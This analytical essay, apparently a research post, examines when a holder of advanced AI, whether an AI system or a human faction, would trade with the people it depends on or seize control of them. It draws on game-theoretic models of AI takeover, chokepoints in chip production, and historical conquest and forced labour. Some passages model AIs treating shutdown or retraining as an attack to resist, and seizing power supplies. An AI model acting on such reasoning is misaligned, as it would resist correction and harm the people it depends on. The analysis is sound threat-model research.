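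Whether AI research could then accelerate on its own depends on how much additional research effort improves algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling that effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each improvement lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, and their work leads to another improvement at least as large. If doubling effort improves algorithms only 1.5-fold, the next two rounds bring gains of about 1.27-fold and 1.15-fold, and the acceleration fades out. Evidence from past research suggests a good chance that additional effort improves algorithms enough to sustain the acceleration, but it may not.

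Even self-sustaining AI research would run on existing chips, in buildings that other people power and repair. It might bring physical independence sooner by designing better robots, but the research alone wouldn't produce them.

### What full independence would take

In an earlier Planned Obsolescence post from January 2026, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair the power stations and data centres it runs on. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon wafers, build lithography machines and chip plants, and make the robots that do all this.

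A holder of advanced AI with loyal, paid or coerced workers could profit from seizing control long before AI production becomes self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Self-sufficiency matters because other people could then no longer withhold anything AI production needs.

She thinks it might arrive within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Her estimate assumes that AI becomes much more capable in general, that chipmakers and their suppliers race to automate, and that regulation and habit delay them by no more than a couple of years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

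Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robot hardware. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their AI is poor, which progress in AI would fix. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, since robots lack a human hand's sense of touch and would need constant repair. He has seen similar forecasts fail. Six years ago he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to become widespread because they already worked well, but they still aren't widespread.

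Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people a nearly independent AI would need. Cotra suggests that a thousand unskilled people, following instructions through earpieces, might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the last 1 per cent of many jobs needs a person on site, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. A holder could feed, guard and coerce a thousand people in one compound, but would find it much harder to control tens of millions spread over many countries.

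Other estimates concern how fast an automated economy could grow. Davidson and Hadshar note that American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add each year, so factories that made only more factories could double in about two years. They shorten this to about a year to allow for better management by AI, though in an appendix they settle on "a few years". Binder uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculates that a fully automated economy would double its output about every year, or in well under two years including construction delays.

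Both calculations assume AI that can already do all cognitive work and control robots as well as people control their bodies. Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, which he considers conservative. He says that current systems are not close to the AI he assumes, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

Building up a robot workforce from a small base also takes time. Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Reaching 100 million from there takes ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year and twenty at one every two years. Lee likewise allows 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to robots on that scale, so much of his disagreement with the optimists is about when the prototype arrives. The build-up could be faster if car factories switched to making robots. Binder expects annual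 production in the tens of millions within a few years of the start.

He also argues that a few tasks only humans can do would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. This is a reasonable point about growth, but those workers could still have leverage, because if the remaining tasks are essential and everyone who can do them stops, production stops too.

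### Automation that pays for itself

Outsiders might also withhold investment, since workers' savings help pay for new machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define *breakaway* as the point where automation no longer needs those savings. AI workers produce as labour does, but they are also capital, because somebody owns them and reinvests what they earn. Breakaway happens when the savings from physical capital and AI labour cover the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further.

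Suppose output is 100. Physical capital earns 30, AI labour earns 14 and human workers earn 56. The owners of capital and AI save half their income, or 22, and continued automation costs 25, so they need 3 from workers' savings. Now suppose further automation doubles AI's earnings to 28 and cuts human earnings to 42. The owners save 29 and no longer need the workers' money. If output fell to 95 while the shares stayed the same, the owners would earn about 55 and save more than 27, which is still enough. One of the paper's main results is that automation can pay for itself even when it makes the economy less productive, because it moves income to the people who reinvest it in automation.

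The reasoning holds up, but it concerns money. In the example the workers still earn 42 per cent of income at breakaway, and a strike would still do serious damage. The paper's production formula lets one calculate how much. Leaving out AI's effect on the productivity of human workers, it is

Y = K^α · M^(1−α), with M = ((1 − β)·L^ρ + β·Λ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is physical capital, L is human labour, Λ is AI labour, β is the share of tasks that AI does, α is capital's share of income and ρ measures how easily AI labour replaces human labour. Take α = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, with equal amounts of human and AI labour. If every human worker walks out, output falls by 62 per cent, so independence is 0.38.

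The paper assumes that ρ is positive, so production never stops entirely, as in Hirshleifer's model. The formula therefore cannot represent an engineer whose absence closes a chip plant, although the paper calls the remaining human tasks "human-essential". A holder that had reached breakaway could still depend on that engineer.

### How the inputs compare

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and they apply to a holder that does not already control the supplier. The replacement times for labour and research are the least certain because they depend on forecasts about AI systems and robots that nobody has built.

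| Input | Can outsiders withhold it? | Can force take it in working order? | How soon could the holder replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Yes. One company makes them, though a refusal takes years to hurt | Installed machines, until they need parts and service. The ability to build new ones, probably not | China hopes for 2028 to 2030; outside experts doubt it can within a decade |
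| Leading-edge chip plants | Yes. Very few companies run them | Buildings and tools, yes. Output would suffer without the staff | Three to five years with willing suppliers, longer without |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, if three companies act together. During a shortage, one may be enough | Much as for chip plants | Probably several years |
| Electricity and grid connections | Yes, and immediately, but there are many possible suppliers | Largely, if the crews stay | Sooner for one site than for a country, where even a robot boom takes about four years to double generation |
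| Construction and maintenance labour | Only if very many people refuse together | Partly. Routine work is the easiest to compel | Under ten years (Cotra) to several decades (Lee) |
| Specialist engineers | Yes. Small groups could do it | Poorly. Much of what they know is unwritten | 12 to 18 months to train others with their help; possibly decades without it, unless AI learns the work first |
| Research work | Yes, though existing AI models would keep running | Models and code, yes. The researchers' judgement, less so | Perhaps a few years, if Cotra is right |

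## When dependence gives a holder reason to trade

Three models written with AI in mind weigh what a holder gains by trading with the people it needs against what it could take from them by force. They differ mainly on how long people will have something to sell.

### From one fight to many trades

The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats humans and AIs as two players who each choose to attack or ignore the other. It assumes the AIs have roughly human abilities, with a wide margin either way, and goals that differ at least somewhat from ours. Retraining an AI or switching it off counts as an attack by humans, since either stops it from pursuing its goals. The AIs attack by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing theirs.

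| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if they do. The same is true for the AIs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down and so have nothing more to lose.

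This result depends on how much output survives an attack. If the victim does not fight back, the attacker ends up with 5,000 of the 6,000 that peace would have produced, so retained output is 0.83. If retained output were below one half, the attacker would get less than the 3,000 it has at peace. Each side would then prefer peace if it expected the other to stay peaceful, but would still attack if it expected an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, and they chose theirs partly because it is the hardest to escape. An AI that depended heavily on people might well face a game that is easier to escape.

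The two sides can't rely on a treaty, because no court would be left to hear the case if an AI broke a promise not to overthrow everyone. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI trading a vaccine for computing power. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each party, while a party that takes the goods and gives nothing gets 5. A court that makes the cheater pay damages reduces the return from cheating to 2, so both parties keep the deal.

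One proposal would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as corporations can. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce these rights in a crisis. If the rights work, each side can choose in each round of a repeated game to trade, which earns 3, or to attack, which earns 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned 5,001, slightly more than an attack in the first round would have.

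That sum counts a gain in the last round the same as a gain in the first. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more rounds are needed, but with enough discounting, no number of rounds is enough. If a player values each round's gain at a fraction δ of the previous round's, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, it is worth 300.

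How patient a player must be to prefer trade depends on how often the parties trade. A player that trades once a day could discount next year's gains by almost 20 per cent and still prefer trade, but one that trades once a year would have to value next year's gain at 99.94 per cent or more of this year's. The holder is comparing its yearly income from trade with a one-off prize, and the numbers for both are only illustrative.

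Even when trade is worth enough to favor peace, fear of an attack can start a fight, because each side's best response to an attack is to attack. For example, if trade is worth a total of 6,000 to each side, a side does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of an immediate attack is more than one half.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade and peace go together among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two groups had roughly equal abilities, and neither was about to make the other's work worthless.

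Salib and Goldstein make an exception for the most powerful AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans, nor face any risk" from attacking them. Such an AI might still buy land or minerals from people for a while, but that trade ends once it has bought what it wants. Lasting peace therefore depends on human work remaining worth buying.

### When nobody can punish the holder

Thompson considers an AI that gives no weight to people's welfare and can either buy their zinc or steal it. He takes away their defences one at a time.

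While people can still punish the AI, it buys the zinc if it expects them to punish theft. They will do so only if punishing harms them less than letting the theft go. Suppose they would lose 10 from a theft, and the only effective penalty is to shut down data centres that their hospitals and banks rely on, which would lose them 30. The AI can predict that they will put up with the theft. Punishment is easier when the AI needs people, but it does them more harm when they also need the AI. In Thompson's model, the two sides meet only once. If they kept meeting, people might accept the larger loss now to deter later thefts.

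Now suppose the local AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people will move part of their zinc production to a rival. It may therefore do better by taking only as much as people will tolerate without leaving. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Competition restrains the AI only if a rival would take less and the AIs don't collude. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or AIs that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party. Competition also protects only what can move, which includes engineers but not chip plants.

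If people cannot leave either, the AI in effect owns everything they will ever make. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler in this position has an *encompassing interest* in its subjects' prosperity, because the less they produce, the less it can take. The AI may then prefer a yearly tax to one large theft, which would give people less reason to produce.

Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything now, T what it gets each year by taxing, and s what it can take each year after a theft. (In this formula only, s is not the peaceful share.) If the AI values each year's income at a fraction δ of the previous year's, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

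T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and therefore

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, the AI taxes if δ is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and stealing is worth 145, but at δ = 0.8, taxing is worth 100 and stealing is worth 120.

Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. But to prefer trade, it also has to expect to stay in charge. If it sees a 20 per cent chance each year that a newer system will replace it, its discount factor δ is at most 0.8, which is low enough that it steals. Some safety researchers hope to make AIs less power-hungry by making them short-sighted. Thompson warns that such an AI would have more reason to steal if it became very powerful anyway.

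The formula also assumes that human output stays worth taxing. If that output loses a tenth of its value every year because machines do more of the work, an AI with δ = 0.9 values next year's take at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of this year's. That is below the 0.84 threshold, so the AI steals now.

People also occupy land and use electricity that the AI could use itself. If stealing let it earn 15 a year from these resources instead of 5, it would prefer taxing only if δ were above 80/85, or about 0.94. If it could earn more than 20 a year, it would steal however patient it was. Greater patience would then make stealing more attractive, because the AI would give more weight to the higher future income. At 25 a year and δ = 0.9, stealing is worth 325 and taxing is worth 200.

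Thompson concludes that people suffer the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an impatient AI. But they can also suffer it if the AI has a better use for the resources they live on, a possibility Thompson excludes by assuming that T is larger than s.

An AI that taxes people at will has already seized control of them and is not trading with them. An encompassing interest gives the holder a reason not to ruin people, but no reason to leave them free. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery. A patient slave-owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that raised their output.

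Finally, Thompson considers an all-powerful AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, so the AI would find little to steal. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and its best alternative is worth 8. It pays if it values a later delivery at at least 80 per cent of an immediate one. If it is less patient, it ignores people, and they live at subsistence.

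By Thompson's own payoffs, people who are paid in advance do better than people whom an AI taxes every year, although he presents payment in advance as the bleakest of his cases. Those paid in advance can hold back production before the AI acts, whereas the taxed people in his model have no decisions to make. That advantage would disappear if the AI could take the mine and run it, or force the miners to work.

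Thompson also briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, but that its work might greatly harm people as a by-product, and that they might be able to pay it to stop. It is hard to see what people could offer an AI that had no use for anything of theirs.

### How much independence exchange can survive

Mohseni models an AI that needs people but doesn't care about them. People get a share x of all resources, and the AI keeps the rest. If people cooperate, the AI's output is proportional to what it keeps, 1 − x. Without them, it keeps everything but produces only a fraction θ of what it could with their help, where θ measures its independence. The AI therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ.

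A deal also has to give people enough. They need some minimum share, x̄, to keep working and to maintain their institutions and infrastructure. They need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. Exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

People need a smaller share if AI makes their resources more productive. In the formula for human welfare that Mohseni uses, people whose resources become four times as productive need a quarter of what they had, so x_h = 0.25. If x̄ is at most 0.25, exchange can work until independence reaches 0.75.

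At θ = 0.6, for example, the AI would give up as much as 0.4 of the resources, so any share between 0.25 and 0.4 suits both sides. At θ = 0.8, it would give up at most 0.2, which is below the 0.25 minimum. If resources became ten times as productive, the limit on independence could rise to 0.9. If people needed a share of 0.3 just to keep working, the limit would be 0.7, however productive their resources were.

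The AI's capability does not appear in the condition. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with people's help and without it, so their help is worth the same fraction of its output as before. A vastly superhuman AI could therefore be a good trading partner if it stayed dependent. Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability, which would also make an AI's promises about future shares hard to trust. He does not prove this and allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

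Trade can continue after independence passes the limit. If x̄ is 0.05, an AI at θ = 0.8 still gains from any deal that gives people a share between 0.05 and 0.2, so it has a reason to keep them alive and working. But even with a share of 0.2, people would have only four-fifths of what they had before AI, after allowing for higher productivity.

If an AI can force people to work, it will compare a deal with the output it could keep through coercion, rather than with its independence, θ. Without coercion, an AI with a θ of 0.4 would give up as much as 60 per cent of output for willing cooperation. If it could easily seize control and keep 80 per cent of output through coercion, it would give up at most 20 per cent.

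People who can damage the AI can ask for more. Let γ be the output the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI will then give up as much as 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 0.8, a γ of 0.1 raises this from 0.2 to 0.3, enough to restore people's old standard of living. If the AI's output then grew tenfold and people could do no more damage than before, γ would fall to 0.01 and they could get at most 0.21.

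This kind of leverage is closer to deterrence than to trade. An AI at θ = 0.8 that gives people 0.25 keeps 0.75, which is less than the 0.8 it could produce by itself. It gives them this share to avoid a fight, and it would be better off if they did not exist.

### Bargaining power and chokepoints

People may not get a deal that leaves them better off than before AI, even when one is possible. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's bargaining solution that gives the two sides different weights. The AI's weight, called its *bargaining power*, represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself.

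The table applies his formulas to an AI with an independence of 0.5 when resources are four times as productive as before. It assumes that if bargaining broke down, people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare and the AI would lose only their cooperation. It also assumes that a share of 0.05 is enough for people to keep working.

| AI's bargaining power (0 to 1) | People's share | What people have, adjusted for productivity (before AI = 1) |
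|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Close to 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The AI depends on people equally in every row. Even if its independence is zero, a very strong bargainer pays them only the greater of what keeps them working and what they would have if bargaining failed.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. The condition on independence held in 62 per cent of them, but exchange alone left people better off than before AI in only 37 per cent. The difference comes from the AI's bargaining power. He warns that these percentages depend on the ranges he sampled and are not probabilities.

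If several AIs competed for human partners, they would bid up people's share, but never above 1 − θ, because human cooperation isn't worth more than that to any of them.

Competition among people weakens their bargaining position with an AI that needs what they supply. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. Suppose an input is worth 40 to the AI, and a supplier that doesn't sell is left with 5. A sole supplier could get anything between 5 and 40. If an identical group can supply the same input, the two undercut each other until the seller gets only 5, even though the AI needs the input just as much as before.

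In this model, a supplier earns more than its disagreement point only if it controls a chokepoint. The only company that makes EUV machines can bargain for more, but millions of workers who follow an AI's instructions through earpieces cannot, even if the AI would lose as much output without all of them as without the machines.

Mohseni gives the example of a small elite, 5 per cent of the population, that controls computing and its supply chain. Until independence reaches 0.92, the elite stays better off than before AI even if the AI does not care about it at all. Everyone else already needs a great deal of care from the AI when independence is 0.5. But Mohseni assumes here that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. When both are equal across the two groups, the majority needs no care from the AI at 0.5 either.

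### Comparative advantage

The main argument that people will always have something to sell is *comparative advantage*, the idea that a person can find work with someone who is better at everything, because that someone gains more by spending their time on other tasks. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on it.

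An AI might be in the lawyer's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of chips. Every chip-hour it spends steering a repair robot is lost to the search, so it might pay people to look after its servers. If it became more capable, it would give up even more progress on the search for each chip-hour spent on repairs. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy from such work. In a footnote, Thompson uses the same argument to explain why a superintelligent AI would want zinc from human miners.

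Dependence gives the AI reason to trade only if it always has a valuable use for more of whatever it is short of, and people don't need much of the same thing. A shortage of AI chips, which exists in 2026, meets the second condition because people don't need those chips to live, but a shortage of energy doesn't. Salib and Goldstein accept Noah Smith's point that the AI could gain by starving people if energy were short, and they expect it would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply.

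Even when a shortage of chips gives the AI reason to hire people, the shortage may not last. Suppose a repair would take the AI one chip-hour, which it values at 100. It would then pay a person up to 100 to do the repair. If it can build more chips until an extra chip-hour costs only 5 in materials and power, it will pay at most 5. A person who needs 10 to live on can't survive on that wage. Mohseni cites economic models in which wages in general fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work once AI can do every task.

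People still have a comparative advantage in this example, because they can do the repair for the AI at some price, but that does not guarantee a price they can live on. Similarly, a horse can still pull a cart, but few people would feed one for that. Mohseni notes that most of the American horse and mule population disappeared when tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals.

Mohseni grants that comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, but what people add (1 − θ) must also exceed the share of resources they need (x_h). If human work accounts for 5 per cent of the AI's output, the AI will give up at most 5 per cent of the resources for it, but in the example with resources four times as productive, people need 25 per cent. They get even the 5 per cent only if the AI cannot buy the same work from somebody else.

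People could also keep working for one another, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an independent AI took nothing they have. But an AI that could outbid them for land, energy and materials would make them poorer without any violence. People who own these resources could live on the high prices, provided the AI keeps paying and doesn't take the resources by force.

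### When people hold the AI

If AI systems remain under control, the strong party in these models is a company, a government or a faction. A company already has the rights that Salib and Goldstein want to give to AIs, so their remedy gives it nothing new. It must still weigh the income from trade against what it could seize, and it may attack because it expects someone else to attack. Thompson's patience condition may be harder for a human holder to meet. An official who expects to lose power within two years has little reason to protect the next decade's tax revenue.

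In Mohseni's model, alignment becomes the holder's care for everyone else. Care is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the holder puts on other people's welfare, with the rest on its own goals. Take a holder that needs nobody and has all the bargaining power. It leaves people better off than before AI only if this weight is above

κ/(κ + w)

where κ is what one more unit of resources is worth to the holder's own goals, and w is what that unit would add to other people's welfare when they are as well off as before AI. With resources four times as productive, w is about 1.47. If κ is 1, a weight just above 0.40 is enough. If κ is 10, the holder needs 0.87, and if κ is 100, it needs 0.99. The numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs, but in any units a holder with a greater appetite for resources has to care more.

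Human holders may have an advantage here, because someone who mostly wants comfort and esteem might run out of uses for more resources, and moderate care for others could then be enough to restrain them. But a government that wants to outgrow a rival may never have enough. A holder might also be generous to its family, party or country and indifferent to everyone else.

A company may also depend less on outsiders than its AI depends on people, because it commands its own staff. Suppose the AI could produce 30 per cent of output alone and 60 per cent with the company's loyal engineers. People as a whole could then get at most 70 per cent by exchange with the AI, but outsiders could get at most 40 per cent by exchange with the company, which would pay its engineers out of what it kept.

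## When dependence gives a holder reason to seize

The need that leads a holder to trade can also give it a motive to attack, if force would keep the supply going. The evidence on when force works comes mostly from historical cases in which armies occupied factories, landlords stopped scarce workers from leaving, and states fought over oil.

### Conquered industrial economies

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, found that the conqueror of a modern country could usually profit if it was ruthless enough to crush opposition. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that such conquests could not pay, because the people would strike, sabotage and rebel. Liberman studied five cases: the German occupations of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and of Western Europe in the Second, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet control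 of Eastern Europe. The occupation of Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation did not pay much, which he attributed to a lack of ruthlessness.

He also thought modern economies were easier to exploit than poor ones, because people who don't grow their own food have to work or starve, and the technology that helps them organise also helps the police watch them.

Germany's occupation of France shows how much a conqueror can extract. It charged France 400 million francs a day for the costs of occupation, far more than the occupation actually cost, and spent the money on French goods. It also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued its own currency by at least half. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the yearly payments:

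| Year | French payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The shares are probably somewhat too high, because the GDP figures leave out a large black market. After adjusting for inflation, the payments still came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. Germany kept its costs low by leaving the collaborating French government at Vichy to raise the money. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that Germany also conscripted 649,000 French civilians for its factories. Together with prisoners of war, they made up about a tenth of the French labour force.

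However, a conqueror collects only part of the output that survives. Suppose a country's output falls from 100 to 80 after an invasion and the occupier takes 40 per cent of what remains. The occupier gets 32, and the population needs much of the other 48 to stay alive and working. The basic inequality for seizure assumes the winner keeps all the surviving output, so it overstates the gain from capturing an economy that depends on human labour.

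Liberman also left out the cost of winning the war and any retaliation by other states. He accepts that conquest usually loses money once these are included. His cases are therefore evidence that coercion can keep retained output high, but not that starting the wars was worthwhile.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, criticised Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman could only study countries that an army had conquered and held, and people who give up early may be easier to exploit. France fell in six weeks, but Britain might have been much harder to run if Germany had invaded it. Brooks also thinks the only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, counts against Liberman. One estimate put the empire's cost at up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe.

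### Capturing an economy that runs on knowledge

Brooks argues more broadly that production has changed since those occupations. An army can carry off grain and machinery, but many modern machines are of little use without the people trained to run them. The most skilled people are also the most likely to flee, though Brooks concedes that a conqueror who closed the borders quickly could keep most of them.

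Engineers who stay after a seizure may invent less. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but not whether an engineer is thinking about the problem at hand. Close supervision also tends to stifle new ideas, and investors will not fund risky projects under a ruler who might confiscate the proceeds. Lost innovation matters more in an industry that changes fast. If a captured chip plant stopped improving while its rivals got 30 per cent better every year, it would be at about a quarter of their level after five years.

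Firms also spread production across countries. A conqueror might once have captured everything needed to build a car, but now it might get only a transmission factory. It could try to sell the transmissions, but carmakers would switch to a safer supplier.

That part of the argument is much weaker for a chokepoint, because buyers have no other supplier. Brooks himself says that the value of a captured component depends on how important it is and how many other suppliers there are. Whoever captured the only source of an essential component could charge a great deal for it or deny it to rivals, provided the plant still worked. Customers of the most advanced chip plants have few alternatives, which weakens Brooks's argument, but the plants depend on machines, parts and chemicals from abroad, which supports it.

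Foreign investment can also replace conquest. By 1989, American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, so the United States already had much of what it could have gained by invading. This works only while the host country lets foreigners own its companies and take the profits home.

Brooks admits that his theory has no strong direct test, because hardly anyone has conquered an advanced economy since 1945. That rarity is consistent with his view that conquest is no longer profitable, but nuclear weapons and alliances could also explain it.

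Brooks's theory also does not easily explain why powerful countries no longer conquer weak, oil-rich ones, since producing oil takes far fewer skilled people than running a modern manufacturing economy. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz, 2021) offers an explanation based on the conqueror's productivity. A more productive country needs fewer people and machines to win a war, but it gives up more civilian output for each one it uses. Suppose its civilian productivity quadruples while its military productivity only doubles. It then needs half as many people for a conquest, but each could have produced four times as much at home, so it gives up twice as much civilian output as before.

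Coe and Markowitz find that innovation since at least 1950 has been mostly for civilian uses, which should make conquest less profitable as countries get richer. They used the costs of comparable wars to estimate what the United States and Iraq could each gain by conquering the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf. Higher productivity lowered the estimated profit enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's most productive states.

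For AI, this result depends on whether civilian or military productivity grows faster. If AI doubled civilian productivity and quadrupled military productivity, the same conquest would cost half as much as before.

### Raiding or trading for land

Land is easier to exploit than a factory, since a new owner can farm it without the old owner's help. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, studied how settlers in the United States got land from Native Americans. Both sides lose by fighting, so in the model the two sides negotiate unless fighting brings smaller losses or bargaining gets harder. As The American Conservative explains, better weapons can reduce one side's losses from fighting, and clear land rights that other tribes recognise make bargaining easier.

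Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and after the army expanded in the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped.

They largely blame the standing army that the United States set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send soldiers at other people's expense, and officers needed battles to win promotion. A holder with automated forces might be in a similar position to those settlers, since it could fight without risking its own life or persuading anyone else to risk theirs.

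The dates fit this explanation but do not prove it. The frontier was moving west in the same decades, so settlers were also dealing with different peoples and different systems of land rights. A treaty was also not necessarily a free exchange. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for the land it bought.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, build this into a model. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, which can include driving away game. The Indigenous people choose how much to resist. The settlers then offer a payment for the land, and if the Indigenous people refuse, they go to war.

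A simplified version leaves out the costs of violence and resistance. The land is worth V to the settlers and B to the people living on it, and the settlers would win a war with probability p. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be how much the Indigenous people value each unit of payment, which depends on how far they rely on the settlers' economy. They accept a payment M if

γM ≥ (1 − p)B

The settlers prefer paying to fighting if V − M is at least pV. Both conditions can hold only if γV ≥ B.

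Suppose V = 100, B = 40 and p = 0.6. If γ is 1, the settlers can buy the land for 16 and keep 84, while a war would be worth 60 to them. If γ is 0.3, the lowest acceptable payment is 53, which would leave the settlers 47, so they fight. If the settlers first drive off the game, so that the land is worth only 20 to its people, the price at γ = 1 falls from 16 to 8.

In this model, the seller's dependence prevents war because a dependent seller will accept a lower price to sell. A holder of advanced AI would more easily reach a bargain with people who wanted its services than with people who had little use for anything it could offer.

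### Scarce workers and forced labour

A conqueror can use land without its owners, but has to force captured workers to work. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that employers have the most reason to coerce workers when workers are scarce. Where free land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so a landowner has to pay them nearly everything they produce. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all coexist. As Russia opened new land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the state took away the peasants' right to leave their landlords, completing the process with a law code in 1649.

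In Western Europe, by contrast, serfdom declined over the centuries after the Black Death, even though the plague had made labour very scarce by killing a third or more of the population in many places. Domar knew that scarcity alone could not explain this. Landowners also need a government willing and able to hold workers in place.

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain how labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. In their model, an employer can spend money on guns and guards to make refusing a job worse for a worker, who will then accept lower pay. The employer pays only when the work succeeds, so coercion saves more money when the worker tries harder and succeeds more often. Coercion and effort therefore tend to rise together.

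When workers are scarce, each one's output is more valuable, which gives employers a reason to coerce them. But scarcity also gives workers better alternatives, such as another employer or a town to escape to. Those alternatives make them more expensive to employ, so employers ask for less effort and gain less from coercion. In the basic model, if the employer still pays some wage, the amount of coercion depends on the gap between the value of success and the worker's alternative.

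Suppose success is worth 100 to the employer and the worker's alternative is worth 60. If scarcity raises these values to 130 and 70, the gap grows from 40 to 60 and the employer uses more coercion. If scarcity instead raises them to 130 and 100, the gap shrinks to 30 and the employer uses less.

Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found evidence of the first effect in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013). Until 1875, British employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving their jobs before their contracts ended. Prosecutions rose when demand for a district's main products rose, which is when workers had the most to gain by leaving. After Parliament repealed the law, wages rose more in places where employers had prosecuted more often.

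The engineers who keep a chip plant running are scarce and produce something very valuable, so a holder would have a lot to gain by coercing them. As long as they can move abroad, they have good alternatives. If a conqueror closed the border, those alternatives would get much worse, but the engineers' work would be just as valuable.

Brooks's point about supervision would still apply to them, but it isn't decisive. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union made imprisoned engineers design weapons, and Andrei Tupolev's team designed a successful bomber while under arrest. AI might also make skilled work easier to supervise, if it could tell whether an engineer was working slowly on purpose. The holder would then retain more output after a seizure, even if the AI could not do the engineer's job.

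### Access that may not last

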